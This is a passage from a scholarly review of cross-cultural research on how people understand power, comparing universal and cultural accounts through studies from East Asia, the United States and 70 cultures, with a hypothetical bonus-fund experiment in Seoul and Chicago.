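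| | Vertical (stresses rank) | Horizontal (stresses equality) |
|---|---|---|
| **Individualist** | Personalized power | Little interest in either kind |
| **Collectivist** | No specific prediction | Socialized power |

Zhong and colleagues' claim is about East Asia, so it mostly concerns the cell that Torelli and Shavitt leave open. Evidence that Korean managers see power mainly as a route to prestige would contradict Zhong and colleagues but would not require any change to Torelli and Shavitt's theory. The same finding among Brazilians would instead be a problem for Torelli and Shavitt's theory.

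The two groups also give different reasons for responsible power. In Zhong's model, people feel responsible because their relationships are part of who they are, which doesn't require equality. A mother is not her child's equal, and a Korean department head can feel answerable for her staff without thinking of herself as their equal. Torelli and Shavitt find the wish to help others most clearly among people who dislike differences of rank. A society could have one of these motives without the other. A head who feels responsible because of her relationships with her staff might decide the bonuses alone, after much thought about each person, while one who dislikes differences of rank would be more inclined to ask everybody what seemed fair.

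One could combine the two theories by putting responsibility in the empty cell. Collectivists of both types would then see power as serving others but differ over whether the person in charge should stand above the group. This is a reasonable guess, and the review by Masuda and colleagues comes close to it by attributing a strong sense of duty to vertical collectivists who hold power. But the combined theory draws on results from different measures and different people, and neither programme tested it as a whole.

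### Oyserman's objection

The psychologist Daphna Oyserman had raised a more general problem with the four types before the five studies appeared. In a commentary on an earlier article by Shavitt, Torelli and two colleagues, she welcomed their attention to power, which she thought the field had neglected in favour of individualism. But she argued that making rank a subdivision of individualism and collectivism made it impossible to separate its effects from theirs.

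Shavitt called vertical individualists and horizontal collectivists the two groups that contrasted most strikingly. The first group is individualist and stresses rank, while the second is collectivist and stresses equality, so they sit at opposite corners of the table. If they hold different ideas of power, either difference could be the reason. Perhaps people who put themselves first want power for themselves, or perhaps people who care about rank do, whether or not they are individualists. The second possibility would count against the usual picture of East Asia, because people there accept rank.

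Oyserman added that collectivism correlates strongly with an emphasis on rank. She also thought that researchers had often attributed differences between countries to individualism or collectivism without measuring either.

The later studies answer part of this. Torelli and Shavitt did measure orientation, and their Norwegian students help separate individualism from an emphasis on rank. Shavitt describes Scandinavians as very individualistic but strongly attached to equality. If individualism were enough to make people see power as a means to prestige, Norwegians should have liked prestige brands at least moderately well, but they liked them least of all. So individualism seems to produce the personalized idea only when combined with an emphasis on rank. A complete test would also show whether an emphasis on rank produces the same idea among collectivists, but Torelli and Shavitt made no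 specific prediction for that group.

Scandinavia is also an example of how little a theory of power concepts may explain about a country. Shavitt notes that Scandinavian social policy gives the least fortunate a great deal of help, though people there are not collectivists and have no strong attachment to socialized power. They built their welfare states through taxes and laws. A department in Oslo may divide its bonuses fairly because a union agreement sets the rules, so the department head's idea of power has little effect.

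Oyserman's other complaint is that the scheme overlooks whether people have power. She supports it with experiments by Susan Fiske that varied how much people depended on one another for their results. When two people depended on each other equally, each carefully noted the other's strengths and weaknesses. When only one depended on the other, the person with power relied on general impressions, while the dependent person attended to details and tended to form a favourable picture of the one in charge.

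Oyserman wanted researchers to treat high power, low power and equality as separate conditions and to create them in experiments. She assumed that everyone can think in individualist and collectivist ways and that societies differ in how often daily life calls for each. If so, an experimenter can prompt either way of thinking in anyone and measure the effects. One test she proposed resembles Zhong's in reverse. Researchers would prompt people to think as collectivists, then check whether words about power and equality come to mind more easily. If they do, experiments on collectivism have also been changing people's thoughts about power. Torelli and Shavitt moved towards her approach in 2011, when they studied how power affects the thinking of people with different orientations.

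### How people learn what power is for

These findings do not show where the meanings come from. The usual explanation for East Asia is Confucian teaching, which Gobel and Miyamoto say emphasises mutual obligations between people of unequal rank. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a duke asks about government and Confucius replies that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Readers have traditionally taken this to mean that each title carries duties, so a ruler who neglects his people is failing to be a ruler.

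On this understanding, the department head owes her staff fair treatment because she is their head, whether or not she likes them, and they owe her deference for the same reason. She may therefore feel fully entitled to obedience and still regard the bonus money as something she holds for others. Entitlement and responsibility are then compatible, although the word-recognition experiment treated them as alternatives. A head owes most to her own department and may owe little to job applicants or to the department upstairs. This fits the statement by Zhong and colleagues that the effect of power depends on which groups it touches.

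Management researchers call the workplace version of this relationship paternalistic leadership, a style that joins "strong discipline and authority with fatherly benevolence". Gobel and Miyamoto report that Japanese employees view it favourably, especially the concern for their own and their families' well-being. In one study, employees expected a leader to attend to their personal needs and go out with them after work. But Gobel and Miyamoto also describe high-ranking people in East Asia as restrained in manner and dominant towards subordinates, to the point of punishing them. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which responsibility makes the powerful hold back.

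Old texts also cannot fully explain what people believe now. Most Korean managers, for example, did not learn to run a department from the *Analects*. Cultural psychologists therefore study how children grow up, especially those most likely to hold power later.

Ethnographers in Japan found more stress on group cohesion, and on the responsibilities that come with it, at elite universities and college-preparatory high schools than at low-ranking colleges and high schools whose pupils mostly go straight to work. In the United States, ethnographers found that high-ranking families encouraged self-confidence and uniqueness more than low-ranking families did. So people headed for management hear more about the group in Japan, and more about being special in the United States, than people headed for factory work.

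Surveys about parents' values give similar evidence. American parents of higher social class tend to value self-direction in their children, including curiosity and happiness, while those of lower class tend to value conformity. When researchers asked pupils at a range of Japanese high schools what their parents cared about, those from higher-class families were more likely to mention keeping to social standards and fulfilling expected roles, as well as personal achievement. The parents might have answered differently, but the children's impressions arguably matter more for a theory of learning.

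The broadest evidence comes from a comparison of 60 nations, in which respondents chose up to five qualities that they thought especially important for children to learn at home. Some qualities, such as hard work and self-expression, concerned the self, while others, such as unselfishness and a feeling of responsibility, concerned other people. Across the 60 nations, people with more education were generally more likely to choose the qualities that concerned the self. In Japan, China and Korea, they were more likely to choose the qualities that concerned other people, but in the United States and Australia they were less likely to.

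The limit of five choices may explain some of the American result, because a parent who adds self-expression to a full list has to drop something. The East Asian result is more impressive given the limit, since better-educated people there still chose more of both kinds. But the survey measured education rather than power, and many well-educated people never control anybody's pay. It also asked about children in general, so a father who wants his daughter to be unselfish has not said what she should do if she becomes head of a department.

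These studies also cannot separate teaching from selection. An elite school in Japan may instil a sense of duty to the group, or it may admit pupils who already have one. Gobel and Miyamoto expect both to happen and reinforce each other. High-ranking people raise their children with values that suit their own position, and they also shape the schools and workplaces that later decide who rises. That would explain why a particular idea of power lasts, but it also makes the effect of any single lesson hard to measure.

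People continue to learn what power is for as adults, from what others expect of leaders. One study showed participants a picture of a group and asked them to pick out its leader. Americans were more likely to choose the figure at the front, and Singaporeans the figure at the back, where someone might stand to watch over the rest. Other research found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to blame managers for an organisation's failures, even when the managers were not directly involved. A new manager who sees her predecessor blamed in this way soon learns that her job includes answering for failures she did not directly cause.

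A manager who expects blame may learn responsibility from it, or only caution, because she has a selfish reason to look after her staff. In another study, Japanese and American participants imagined being a chief executive who had to dismiss employees for economic reasons. The Japanese participants were more likely to say they would feel responsible for the dismissed employee and the employee's family. This is better evidence that people have internalized the duty, because no one in the scenario threatened to blame them. However, participants reported only how they expected to feel, and the scenario required them to dismiss the employee either way.

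Upbringing may not be the only influence. If Wang and colleagues are right that having power shapes how people understand it, the head's idea of power may change once she has some, whatever she learned at home and at school.

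## The view that power frees people to act and culture supplies the goal

The universal view and the cultural view may each be right about part of the process. Power could make people everywhere quicker to act on what they want, while upbringing and character determine what they want. If so, the heads in Seoul and Chicago would both become bolder on the day the fund arrived, but in pursuit of different goals.

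The combined view would explain why power has contradictory effects. Galinsky et al. noted that power leads people to show anger and explain events in self-serving ways, but also leads those who already care about others to be generous. If power simply makes people readier to act, it will lead leaders who want to help to do more of it and those who want money to take it.

### The professor's chair

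The evidence on generosity comes from three experiments in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001), which used an older distinction between two attitudes to relationships. Communally minded people help because somebody needs help, while exchange-minded people expect something comparable in return. Chen and colleagues predicted that communally minded people associate power with social responsibility and exchange-minded people with self-interest, so the same reminder of power should prompt different goals in the two groups.

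The reminders of power were unobtrusive: related words in the first experiment and ordinary features of a room in the other two. In one of the latter, participants sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair. They then chose tasks from a set, knowing that someone who had not yet arrived would have to do the rest. Communally minded people in the professor's chair took on more of the work, while exchange-minded people in the same chair left more for the other person.

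This resembles the bonus fund, except that participants divided a burden instead of a benefit. But people in both chairs had the same control over the latecomer's workload. The chair affected only how much they thought about power, so the experiment shows more about what the idea of power prompts people to do than about how gaining it affects them. Priming experiments like this also have a mixed record. In 2012, for example, a team in Brussels failed to reproduce Bargh's well-known finding that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly.

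### Situated focus

Ana Guinote's situated focus theory explains how power could serve such different goals. People without power must track many things, including the moods of those above them. A powerful person can concentrate on whatever matters for her present goal and ignore the rest, which lets her decide and act quickly. When the situation changes, her goal changes and her attention moves with it. In laboratory experiments, participants imagined a social event or a day at work. Those who had been led to feel powerful listed more activities that suited the occasion.

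In her later review, Guinote added that power gives people more energy and persistence in pursuing these goals. Keltner and colleagues' approach theory connects power with good feelings and the pursuit of rewards, but Guinote argues that powerful people's goals are mostly not about pleasure. Goals that come from their role or character usually take priority over food, sex and other pleasures. A head who takes the bonus list seriously might miss lunch to finish it.

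Chen and colleagues' claim differs slightly from Guinote's. They think power itself brings a goal to mind, and that the goal depends on the person. Guinote thinks power strengthens a goal that may have come from anywhere, including the task. Suppose senior management tells the head that the fund is for keeping staff who might leave. If Guinote is right, a communally minded head and an exchange-minded head should both concentrate on keeping staff. If the associations that Chen and colleagues describe are strong enough, the exchange-minded head's attention will still drift towards her own share.

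But the head usually has several goals at once. Her role requires a fair division, her manager wants her to keep the analyst, and she wants a new kitchen. Guinote ranks duties and personal inclinations above simple pleasures, but does not say whether duty or inclination takes priority when they conflict. Other psychologists have argued that power weakens the influence of the situation and makes people rely more on their own values. If so, the manager's instructions should matter less to a powerful head, whereas Guinote's theory suggests they could matter more.

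### Who gets rank and what it allows

Gobel and Miyamoto add culture to this account through two processes. In conferral, groups give high rank to people who pursue what the culture values. In affordance, high rank gives people the means to pursue certain goals and also leads others to expect them to pursue those goals.

On how people confer power, they cite research on elections. When Americans looked at photographs of two unfamiliar candidates and chose the one who seemed more competent, they picked the winner more than two times out of three. Looking competent predicted election results less well in South Korea, and in Japan candidates who looked warm were more likely to win. In a survey of more than 2,300 people in 19 countries, people who followed norms seemed more powerful in collectivist countries, while those who broke them seemed more powerful in individualist ones. These studies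 measure what people look for in a leader, which may differ from how that leader behaves.

Affordance has two parts. High rank brings resources and removes constraints, so people everywhere can pursue their own goals more freely. It also makes them more likely to pursue the goals their culture prizes. In the United States the two kinds of goals are largely the same, because the culture prizes self-expression and personal achievement. In East Asia the culture also prizes meeting obligations to others. Gobel and Miyamoto's central claim is therefore that high rank goes with self-orientation in both regions, and also with other-orientation in East Asia.

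A lottery could separate the two processes. If a company in Seoul chose its department heads at random and they still cared more about their staff than people without power did, conferral could not explain the difference, but affordance could, because the lottery winners would have the same means and face the same expectations as any other head.

One experiment came close to this by assigning people to be leaders or followers in a communication task. In a visual task afterwards, the American leaders focused more narrowly on the main object than the American followers did, while the Japanese leaders paid as much attention to the surroundings as the Japanese followers. Gobel and Miyamoto take this result as support for their view, because they regard attention to context as helpful for fitting in with other people. But if power strengthens the goals that a culture supplies, the Japanese leaders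 should have paid more attention to context than the followers. The result fits a weaker claim, that Japanese culture prevents an effect that power has on Americans.

A survey of employed men in Japan fits the central claim better. Men of higher rank in their organisations were more self-confident than those below them and also conformed more to other people's ideas. However, a survey cannot show whether rank produced these tendencies or companies promoted men who already had them.

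### Surveys in Japan and the United States

*Culture and Social Hierarchy* (Miyamoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence for the claim. The researchers began with 1,805 American adults from a national survey and 1,027 adults from the Tokyo area. They measured socioeconomic status by education and by where people placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. Their measure of self-orientation combined self-esteem, assertive traits and persistence with personal goals. Their measure of other-orientation combined sympathy, traits such as warmth, and the support people said they gave to partners, family and friends.

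People one standard deviation higher in status scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher in self-orientation, after allowing for age and gender (standardized coefficient = 0.397). The link was about equally strong in the two countries.

Miyamoto and colleagues then used World Values Survey data from 2,443 people in Japan and 2,232 in the United States to examine which qualities people thought children should learn. Their index of status here covered education, income, class, type of work and experience of supervising others. Status predicted self-oriented values to a similar degree in both countries (coefficient 0.107). The table shows the results for other-orientation, with a star marking statistically significant coefficients.

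| Measure of social position | Measure of other-orientation | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and ladder combined | Own traits and support given | 0.307* | 0.071* |
| Education only | Own traits and support given | 0.188* | −0.067* |
| Ladder only | Own traits and support given | 0.284* | 0.196* |
| All five indicators combined | Values for children | 0.094* | −0.051* |
| Income only | Values for children | 0.022 | −0.063* |
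| Having supervised others | Values for children | 0.080* | −0.003 |

The pattern matches Gobel and Miyamoto's claim, but socioeconomic status is not power over others. The last row is the most relevant to the department head, since supervisors usually have some power over the people they supervise. In Japan, people who had supervised others chose slightly more of the other-oriented qualities, while in the United States supervising made no difference. Supervisors in both countries also chose slightly more of the self-oriented qualities (0.044 overall). But the survey recorded only whether people had ever supervised anyone, and the outcome was still values for children.

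The coefficients also compare people only with others in their own country. Miyamoto and colleagues standardized the first set of ratings within each country because Japanese and American respondents may use rating scales differently. The coefficient of 0.307 means that higher-status people in Tokyo described themselves as more caring than lower-status people there did, but it doesn't show that they care more about others than higher-status Americans do.

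All these answers are self-reports of attitudes and traits, but Miyamoto and colleagues also report how many people supported their parents financially. Among 4,955 Japanese heads of household with a living parent, 23.5% of those with above-median family incomes had given their parents financial support in the past year, compared with 17.8% of those below the median. Among 1,415 Americans, the worse-off were more likely to give support (37.6%, compared with 23.9% of the better-off). These figures are closer to a measure of conduct, but poorer Americans may give more often because their parents are also poorer and need the money.

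In the comparison of 60 nations, with 85,296 respondents, each step up a nine-point scale of education went with 0.035 more other-oriented qualities in Confucian societies and 0.045 fewer in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that is about a quarter of one quality more or a third of one fewer. In the other six regions, including Africa and Latin America, education had no reliable link with other-oriented values. So an interdependent view of the self does not seem to be enough to make higher-status people more other-oriented, which was already a difficulty for Zhong and colleagues. Miyamoto and colleagues think the Confucian idea of benevolence towards people of lower rank explains the increase in Confucian societies.

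*Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus* (Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska, 2022) seems at first to favour the universal view. It analysed a survey of 48,105 people in 29 mostly European countries. Managers gave more priority than other people to values such as achievement, power and independence, and less to caring for others, tradition and security. Their higher sense of social standing helped to explain the difference, and this did not depend on the country.

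Managers are a better test of power than university graduates, but the study included no East Asian country, so it could not test for the exception that Gobel and Miyamoto predict. The scheme of values also places concern for oneself opposite concern for others, so a manager who gives more priority to one will tend to give less to the other, even if she cares about both more than her staff do.

### What each view predicts for the bonus fund

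Researchers could run the bonus fund as an experiment in Chicago and Seoul, choosing the heads by lottery. Heads with low power would have to submit their division of the 60,000 dollars to the department, which could reject it. Heads with high power would make the final decision without review. An equal split among the twelve people would give each 5,000 dollars. The figures in the table are invented and show only the pattern each view predicts for the head's own share.

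| View | Chicago, low power | Chicago, high power | Seoul, low power | Seoul, high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal: power changes people in the same way | $6,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Cultural: people learn what power is for | $6,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Combined: power frees action and culture supplies the goal | $6,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

The cultural row follows Zhong and colleagues, who expect power to make East Asians hold back. The combined row follows Gobel and Miyamoto, who expect the head in Seoul to become more concerned with both her own goals and her staff.

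If power raised the head's share by the same amount in both cities, the cultural and combined predictions would both be wrong. If the share fell in Seoul, the universal view would be wrong, and Gobel and Miyamoto would have to explain why self-orientation had not appeared. A smaller rise in Seoul than in Chicago would count against Zhong and colleagues and against the strict universal view, though Keltner and colleagues always accepted that culture has some influence on the size of the effect. If power made no difference in Chicago, all three predictions would be wrong. This is a real possibility, because Kim and Guinote found no increase in dishonesty when they assigned power at random.

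A smaller rise in Seoul would still be weak evidence for the combined view, because the share a head keeps does not reveal her motives. Dividing a fixed fund also cannot show both orientations rising together, since whatever she keeps is unavailable to her staff. The researchers would need to record something else she does for them, such as how long she spends on each employee's case or whether she asks senior management for a larger fund. Gobel and Miyamoto's claim would gain much more support if heads in Seoul kept somewhat more for themselves and also put more of this effort into helping their staff.

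### Identifying the goal in advance

A more basic problem with the combined view is that it can explain opposite results without predicting either. If the head in Seoul keeps 4,000 dollars, a defender can say that duty was her active goal. If she keeps 20,000, the defender can say that her own interests were more active that day. Gobel and Miyamoto make such explanations easier by defining other-orientation broadly. Their definition includes enforcing the group's rules, so even anger and punishment by high-ranking people can count as concern for others.

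Researchers can avoid the problem by identifying people's goals before giving anyone power, and by doing so from something other than the behaviour they want to explain. Chen and colleagues did this when they distinguished communally minded from exchange-minded people and predicted that power would affect them in opposite ways. The prediction would have failed if the exchange-minded people in the professor's chair had taken on more of the work.

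The questionnaire on individualism and collectivism can serve the same purpose. Gobel and Miyamoto cite research in which powerful people who scored high on vertical individualism claimed more resources for themselves, while those who scored high on horizontal collectivism were more likely to treat others fairly. Using a person's own score also avoids the ecological fallacy.

Experimenters can also change the goal. In one study that Gobel and Miyamoto describe, Americans of higher social class were less willing than those of lower class to adjust to other people's choices. The difference disappeared when the experimenters prompted participants to think of themselves as connected to others. This supports the idea that goals matter, but the study concerned social class rather than power, and the prompt only made higher-class participants as willing to adjust as lower-class participants.

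For the bonus fund, researchers could measure each head's concern for her staff weeks before the lottery. Suppose the most concerned heads keep 5,000 dollars and the least concerned keep 7,000 when they have low power. If power strengthens existing goals, this gap of 2,000 should widen when nobody checks the list. The most concerned might then keep 3,000 and the least concerned 20,000. If the gap stays at 2,000, the heads' goals matter but power does not strengthen them.

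The same experiment would test whether culture works only by supplying the goal. If it does, heads in Seoul and Chicago who care equally about their staff should respond to power in the same way. If the heads in Seoul still kept less, culture would also have to act in some other way, such as by making them more afraid of blame.

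## How far the differences between societies hold up

The predictions for Seoul and Chicago assume that people in the two cities have different ideas of what power is for. Researchers have studied attitudes to power in many other places, but they have often asked slightly different questions. An analyst in Seoul might believe that a head ought to hold the bonus fund in trust for her staff, notice that his own head keeps most of it, and still respect her. Depending on its questions, a survey would record his view of what power is for, what powerful people do, or how much respect they deserve.

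### Concepts of power in four countries

In *Beliefs About Power and Its Relation to Emotional Experience*, Mondillon, Niedenthal and colleagues (2005) asked 695 university students in France, Germany, Japan and the United States what it means to have power in their own society. The students rated six statements from −3 (disagree strongly) to 3 (agree strongly). The statements concerned controlling one's own life, controlling other people's lives, having to uphold social norms, being free to break those norms, being free to show one's emotions, and influencing other people's emotions.

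Mondillon and colleagues describe no statement on which the Japanese students stood apart from the American, French and German students, as they should have if power means duty in East Asia and entitlement in the West. Only the Germans thought that powerful people could break norms without consequences. They also tended to reject the idea that powerful people must uphold norms, as did the French to some degree. The Americans associated power especially strongly with control over one's own life. The Americans and Japanese expected powerful people to arouse less contempt and other negative emotion than the French and Germans expected. Power distance does not explain this grouping, because Hofstede's scores for Japan and the United States are similar, while France scores higher and Germany lower.

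The published statistics also show how much of the variation in the students' answers lay between countries rather than within them:

share between countries = 3F / (3F + 689)

The share of the variation in students' answers explained by country is 3F / (3F + 689), where F is the test statistic for one statement, 3 is the number of countries minus one, and 689 reflects the number of participants. For the statement about upholding norms, F was 50.61, so the share was 18%. For the other five statements, it was between about 3% and 10%. A student's country therefore did little to predict their idea of power.

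A defender of the cultural view could fairly object that the six statements don't cover what power is for. A head who must uphold norms might have to look after her staff or only dress formally. The students also described their society's view of power rather than their own. Mondillon and colleagues suggest that the Europeans may have thought of politicians, and the Americans and Japanese of business leaders. Having different power-holders in mind could alone explain why the Europeans described power more negatively.

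Experiments on Japanese people given power are also hard to interpret. In 1994 Imai repeated Kipnis's supervisor experiment with Japanese undergraduates and did not find the changes Kipnis had reported. But in 2018 Sasaki found that Japanese participants who had recalled having power made riskier choices than those who had recalled lacking it, as Keltner and colleagues would predict. Both experiments measured the effects of power but not what it meant to the participants. Imai's supervisors may have felt responsible for their workers, or may never have felt powerful.

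### What people see the powerful do

More recently, Wasiel, Yeung and Krys (2025) tried to explain why Confucian societies have remained hierarchical while becoming rich. In *Responsible powerholders may preserve the status quo*, they suggested that people in these societies accept hierarchy because they see those at the top as responsible. They asked 87 people in Hong Kong, 109 in Poland and 107 in the United States to rate statements about police officers, judges, officials, teachers and managers in their own society. The statements included that these people "use power to increase their wealth" and that they "take responsibility for the well-being of others".

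In all three places, participants agreed more with the statements about self-serving behaviour than with those about responsible behaviour. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the Hong Kong data did not support their theory. They then surveyed 978 Americans who matched the national census in age, gender and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.61 for self-serving behaviour and 3.46 for responsible behaviour.

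The Hong Kong sample was a weak test. Most participants were students, who answered the survey as part of their service hours, and the questionnaire was in English, which may have led them to think in Western terms. The researchers excluded 71 people there for failing attention checks, compared with 33 in the United States and 31 in Poland. Evidence from mainland China fits the theory better. Wasiel, Yeung and Krys cite research by Li, Yang and Han, who found that people there see those in high positions as warmer and more moral.

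The statements describe what power-holders do, so even a larger sample would not show what people in Hong Kong think power is for. A low rating could come from a strong belief in responsibility, because someone who believes that officials should serve the public may judge a greedy official more harshly than someone who never expected better. The Hong Kong result is evidence against the claim that people there see their power-holders as responsible, but it gives little evidence of whether they think power-holders should be.

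The researchers borrowed the terms "opportunity" and "responsibility" from Sassenberg and his colleagues, but in the new questionnaire "opportunity" means the chance to enrich oneself, which was not part of the original meaning. This may explain why ratings of opportunity and responsibility were negatively correlated in all three places (−0.41 in the United States, −0.48 in Poland and −0.26 in Hong Kong), although Scholl and colleagues treat the two as separate dimensions.

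### Respect for the powerful in 70 cultures

*Examining the connection between position-based power and social status across 70 cultures* (Wasiel, Górski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 18,096 people conducted between late 2022 and early 2024. Participants rated people high in their society's hierarchy from 0 to 4 on how much control these people have, whether citizens admire and can rely on them, and whether they use their power for themselves or for others.

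The main question was whether participants who thought power-holders had more control also respected them more. The last column of the table shows how many extra points of respect went with each extra point of perceived power. A star marks statistically significant results.

| Region | Cultures | Participants | Extra respect per point of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian Asia | 5 | 909 | 0.28* |
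| Latin America and Caribbean | 9 | 1,739 | 0.23* |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9 | 1,764 | 0.22* |
| Other Asia and Oceania | 6 | 2,758 | 0.16* |
| Middle East and North Africa | 9 | 3,186 | 0.13* |
| Post-Soviet and neighbouring states outside the EU | 8 | 1,775 | 0.05 |
| West, including EU members in eastern Europe | 24 | 5,965 | 0.03 |

People who see power-holders as more powerful also tend to respect them more, except in the West and the post-Soviet states. This tendency is strongest in Confucian Asia, but the difference from Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa is well within the margin of error. Studies that compare only East Asia with the West may therefore mistake a pattern common in much of the world for a specifically East Asian one.

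This pattern fits the idea that an interdependent view of the self matters, since that view is not confined to East Asia. It fits less well with Miyamoto and colleagues' survey, in which Confucian societies stood out. But Miyamoto and colleagues asked what people of higher standing value, whereas Wasiel and colleagues surveyed how people regard those above them. People can respect a department head for her power without thinking she holds it for their benefit.

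People's respect for power-holders was tied more closely to how they thought power-holders used their power than to how much power they thought power-holders had. Each extra point of perceived concern for others went with 0.44 more points of respect, and each extra point of perceived self-interest went with 0.08 fewer. The link between power and respect also varied slightly with these perceptions. It was about 0.20 for someone with average views, 0.22 for someone who rated power-holders one point higher on concern for others, and 0.17 for someone who rated them one point higher on self-interest.

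The figure of 0.44 is probably too high, because the questions overlap. The respect scale covers whether citizens can rely on people higher up, which is close to whether those people take responsibility for citizens' well-being. But the general finding agrees with a comparison of 14 cultures that Wasiel and colleagues cite, in which sacrificing for others and sharing resources raised a person's status everywhere. People outside East Asia therefore also admire those who use power generously. Suspicion of the powerful also extends beyond the West, since the average ratings across all 70 cultures were 2.94 for self-interest and 1.53 for concern for others.

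Wasiel and colleagues found that power distance had no significant effect on the link between power and respect. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, misreport this result when they write that the link is strongest in societies with low power distance. Wasiel and colleagues did find that people in societies they described as more hierarchical respected power-holders less overall. The link was stronger in cultures that value harmony over self-expression and, in exploratory analyses, in those with strict norms or a strong emphasis on tradition and order. Social convention can produce this kind of respect whatever people think of their leaders.

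The survey covers regions that most research on power has neglected, but it covers some of them thinly. The South Asian sample consists of 233 people from India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, all of whom answered in English. All nine questionnaires in sub-Saharan Africa were in English, French or Portuguese, which excluded anyone who could not read a former colonial language. Students made up 99% of participants in Senegal and all of them in Angola. Most participants in the Middle East and North Africa answered in Arabic or Turkish, but 71% of that region's sample came from Algeria and Turkey. Even with better samples, the survey would measure how much Nigerians or Indians respect powerful people and whom they think those people serve, rather than what they think power is for.

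### When the powerful describe power

These surveys mostly asked people about those above them. People who hold power may describe it differently, as Wang and colleagues found in three experiments with 895 Americans. In the first, participants who had recalled having power mostly described it as a means of helping others. The other two tested whether having or lacking power affects how entitled people feel, and whether that in turn affects how they see power.

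In the second experiment, participants recalled having or lacking power and then rated how often powerful people do things such as claiming credit for other people's work. Those who recalled lacking power rated such behaviour as more common (5.60 on a seven-point scale) than those who recalled having it (5.34). This difference statistically accounted for a small part of the effect on construal.

The third experiment used statements about what powerful people feel they deserve, including a place on the Titanic's first lifeboat. Entitlement appeared to account for a larger effect this time, but the published averages contradict the text. Wang and colleagues write that the powerless group saw more entitlement, but report averages of 4.82 for that group and 5.65 for the powerful group.

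Both experiments measured how entitled participants thought powerful people were, not how entitled participants themselves felt. Participants rated entitlement and construal in the same session, and anyone with a low opinion of bosses would tend to give bad ratings on both. The second experiment is reasonable evidence that remembering powerlessness makes people think worse of the powerful, but weak evidence that entitlement leads powerful people to describe power as service.

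Wang and colleagues also did not observe how anyone used power. Their suspicion of a "prosocial gloss" rests on other research that found powerful people often behave selfishly. The possibility of such a gloss is still a serious problem for comparisons between cultures, because power-holders everywhere have a reason to describe their power as service. A head who says she holds the bonus fund in trust makes her staff less likely to question her list, even if she means it.

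If heads in Seoul speak of responsibility more often than heads in Chicago, they may be saying what their audience expects, like the politicians in Shavitt's example. The Americans in the first experiment also spoke well of power after recalling a time when they held it, although Zhong and colleagues associate the West with entitlement.

Research on followers makes this suspicion more plausible. In the survey of 978 Americans, those who saw power-holders as responsible tended to be more submissive to authority and more in favour of hierarchy between groups. Wasiel, Yeung and Krys point out that people may accept hierarchy because they think their leaders are responsible, or may think well of their leaders because they already accept hierarchy.

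Even real help can preserve a hierarchy. In five studies in Germany and Israel, described by Bettache and colleagues, Knab and colleagues distinguished help that makes people self-sufficient from help that keeps them dependent. German participants gave more help that kept refugees dependent when they felt both threatened by them and under social pressure to help. Similarly, a manager who gives an underpaid analyst a generous bonus every year, but never asks senior management to raise his salary, helps him while keeping him dependent on her goodwill.

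However, in the data from the 70 cultures, people who placed themselves higher on a ladder of social standing gave power-holders less respect than those lower down did. That would be odd if everyone near the top defended the hierarchy, although social standing is not the same as power.

Researchers could test whether department heads speak of responsibility only to justify their power by asking heads and their staff separately what a head owes the department. If both groups in Seoul described a duty to look after staff and neither group in Chicago did, the difference would be hard to dismiss as self-justification. If only the heads in Seoul mentioned this duty, self-justification would be more likely. The word-recognition experiment by Zhong's group is less vulnerable to self-justification, but none of the newer studies repeats it, so they test its conclusion only indirectly.

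### Answers and translations

People's habits in answering questionnaires could also create differences between regions. In the 70-culture survey, all the statements about power and respect were worded in the same direction. People who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both, making the link between them look stronger. If this habit is more common in some regions, it explains part of the difference in the table. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because ratings of self-interest and concern for others had a correlation of −0.46, and a general tendency to agree would have pushed that figure up.

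The questions may also mean different things in different places. Researchers check for this by testing whether each statement is tied equally closely to the underlying idea in every group, a condition called metric invariance. A statement about admiration would fail the test if it were a good sign of respect in Ghana but only a sign of politeness in Japan. The scales met this condition across the seven regions but not across the 70 cultures. It is therefore safer to compare the link across regions than between two particular countries. Comparing average levels of respect requires a stricter condition.

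Words like "power" are especially difficult to translate. A translator into Japanese has to choose between *kenryoku*, which suggests the power of the state or of official position, and *chikara*, which can mean strength or ability. *Kenryoku* may make readers think of politicians, while *chikara* may make them think of a capable colleague. Mondillon and colleagues checked their Japanese and German versions by having them translated back into English, and were satisfied with the results. But this check may miss the difference between the two Japanese words, because both can be translated back as "power".

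"Responsibility" is ambiguous even in English. A manager can be responsible for her staff, meaning she should look after them, or responsible for a failure, meaning she takes the blame. A Japanese manager who associates power with responsibility may be thinking mainly that she might have to resign over a failure. To separate the two meanings, researchers could describe a situation instead of using the word, such as by asking whether a manager should give up part of her bonus for an employee who has fallen behind.

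### Differences within countries

Most of the variation in these surveys lies within countries. In the 70-culture data, culture accounted for 14.8% of the variation in respect for power-holders, and the remaining 85% or so was between people in the same culture. Some of that must be measurement error, since answers to the three questions about respect were not closely correlated. Even so, two heads in Seoul could easily differ more from each other than the average head in Seoul differs from the average head in Chicago.

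Student samples hide much of this variation. Few undergraduates have ever controlled anyone's pay, and students in Tokyo and Boston may have more in common with each other than with factory workers in their own countries. Mondillon and colleagues similarly suggest that economic change and the media may be making young Americans and Japanese more alike.

People may also disagree about what counts as power. Bettache and colleagues criticise psychologists for imposing a definition based on control over resources, and point to research by Jeong and colleagues with more than 600 Black Americans. These participants also saw power in their group's resilience, solidarity, alliances, capacity for resistance, and respect from other groups. They would all have counted as American in a comparison with Japan, but a questionnaire about managers and officials would have missed their answers.

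## Whether a change of construal changes what power-holders do

Comparisons between countries cannot show that ideas about power cause differences in conduct, because Seoul and Chicago also differ in labour law, pay and much else. An experimenter can change only how the head thinks about the fund, while her post, power and country stay the same. If the experimenter randomly assigns heads to think of the fund as a responsibility or as an opportunity, and the two groups then divide the money differently, the construal is the likely cause.

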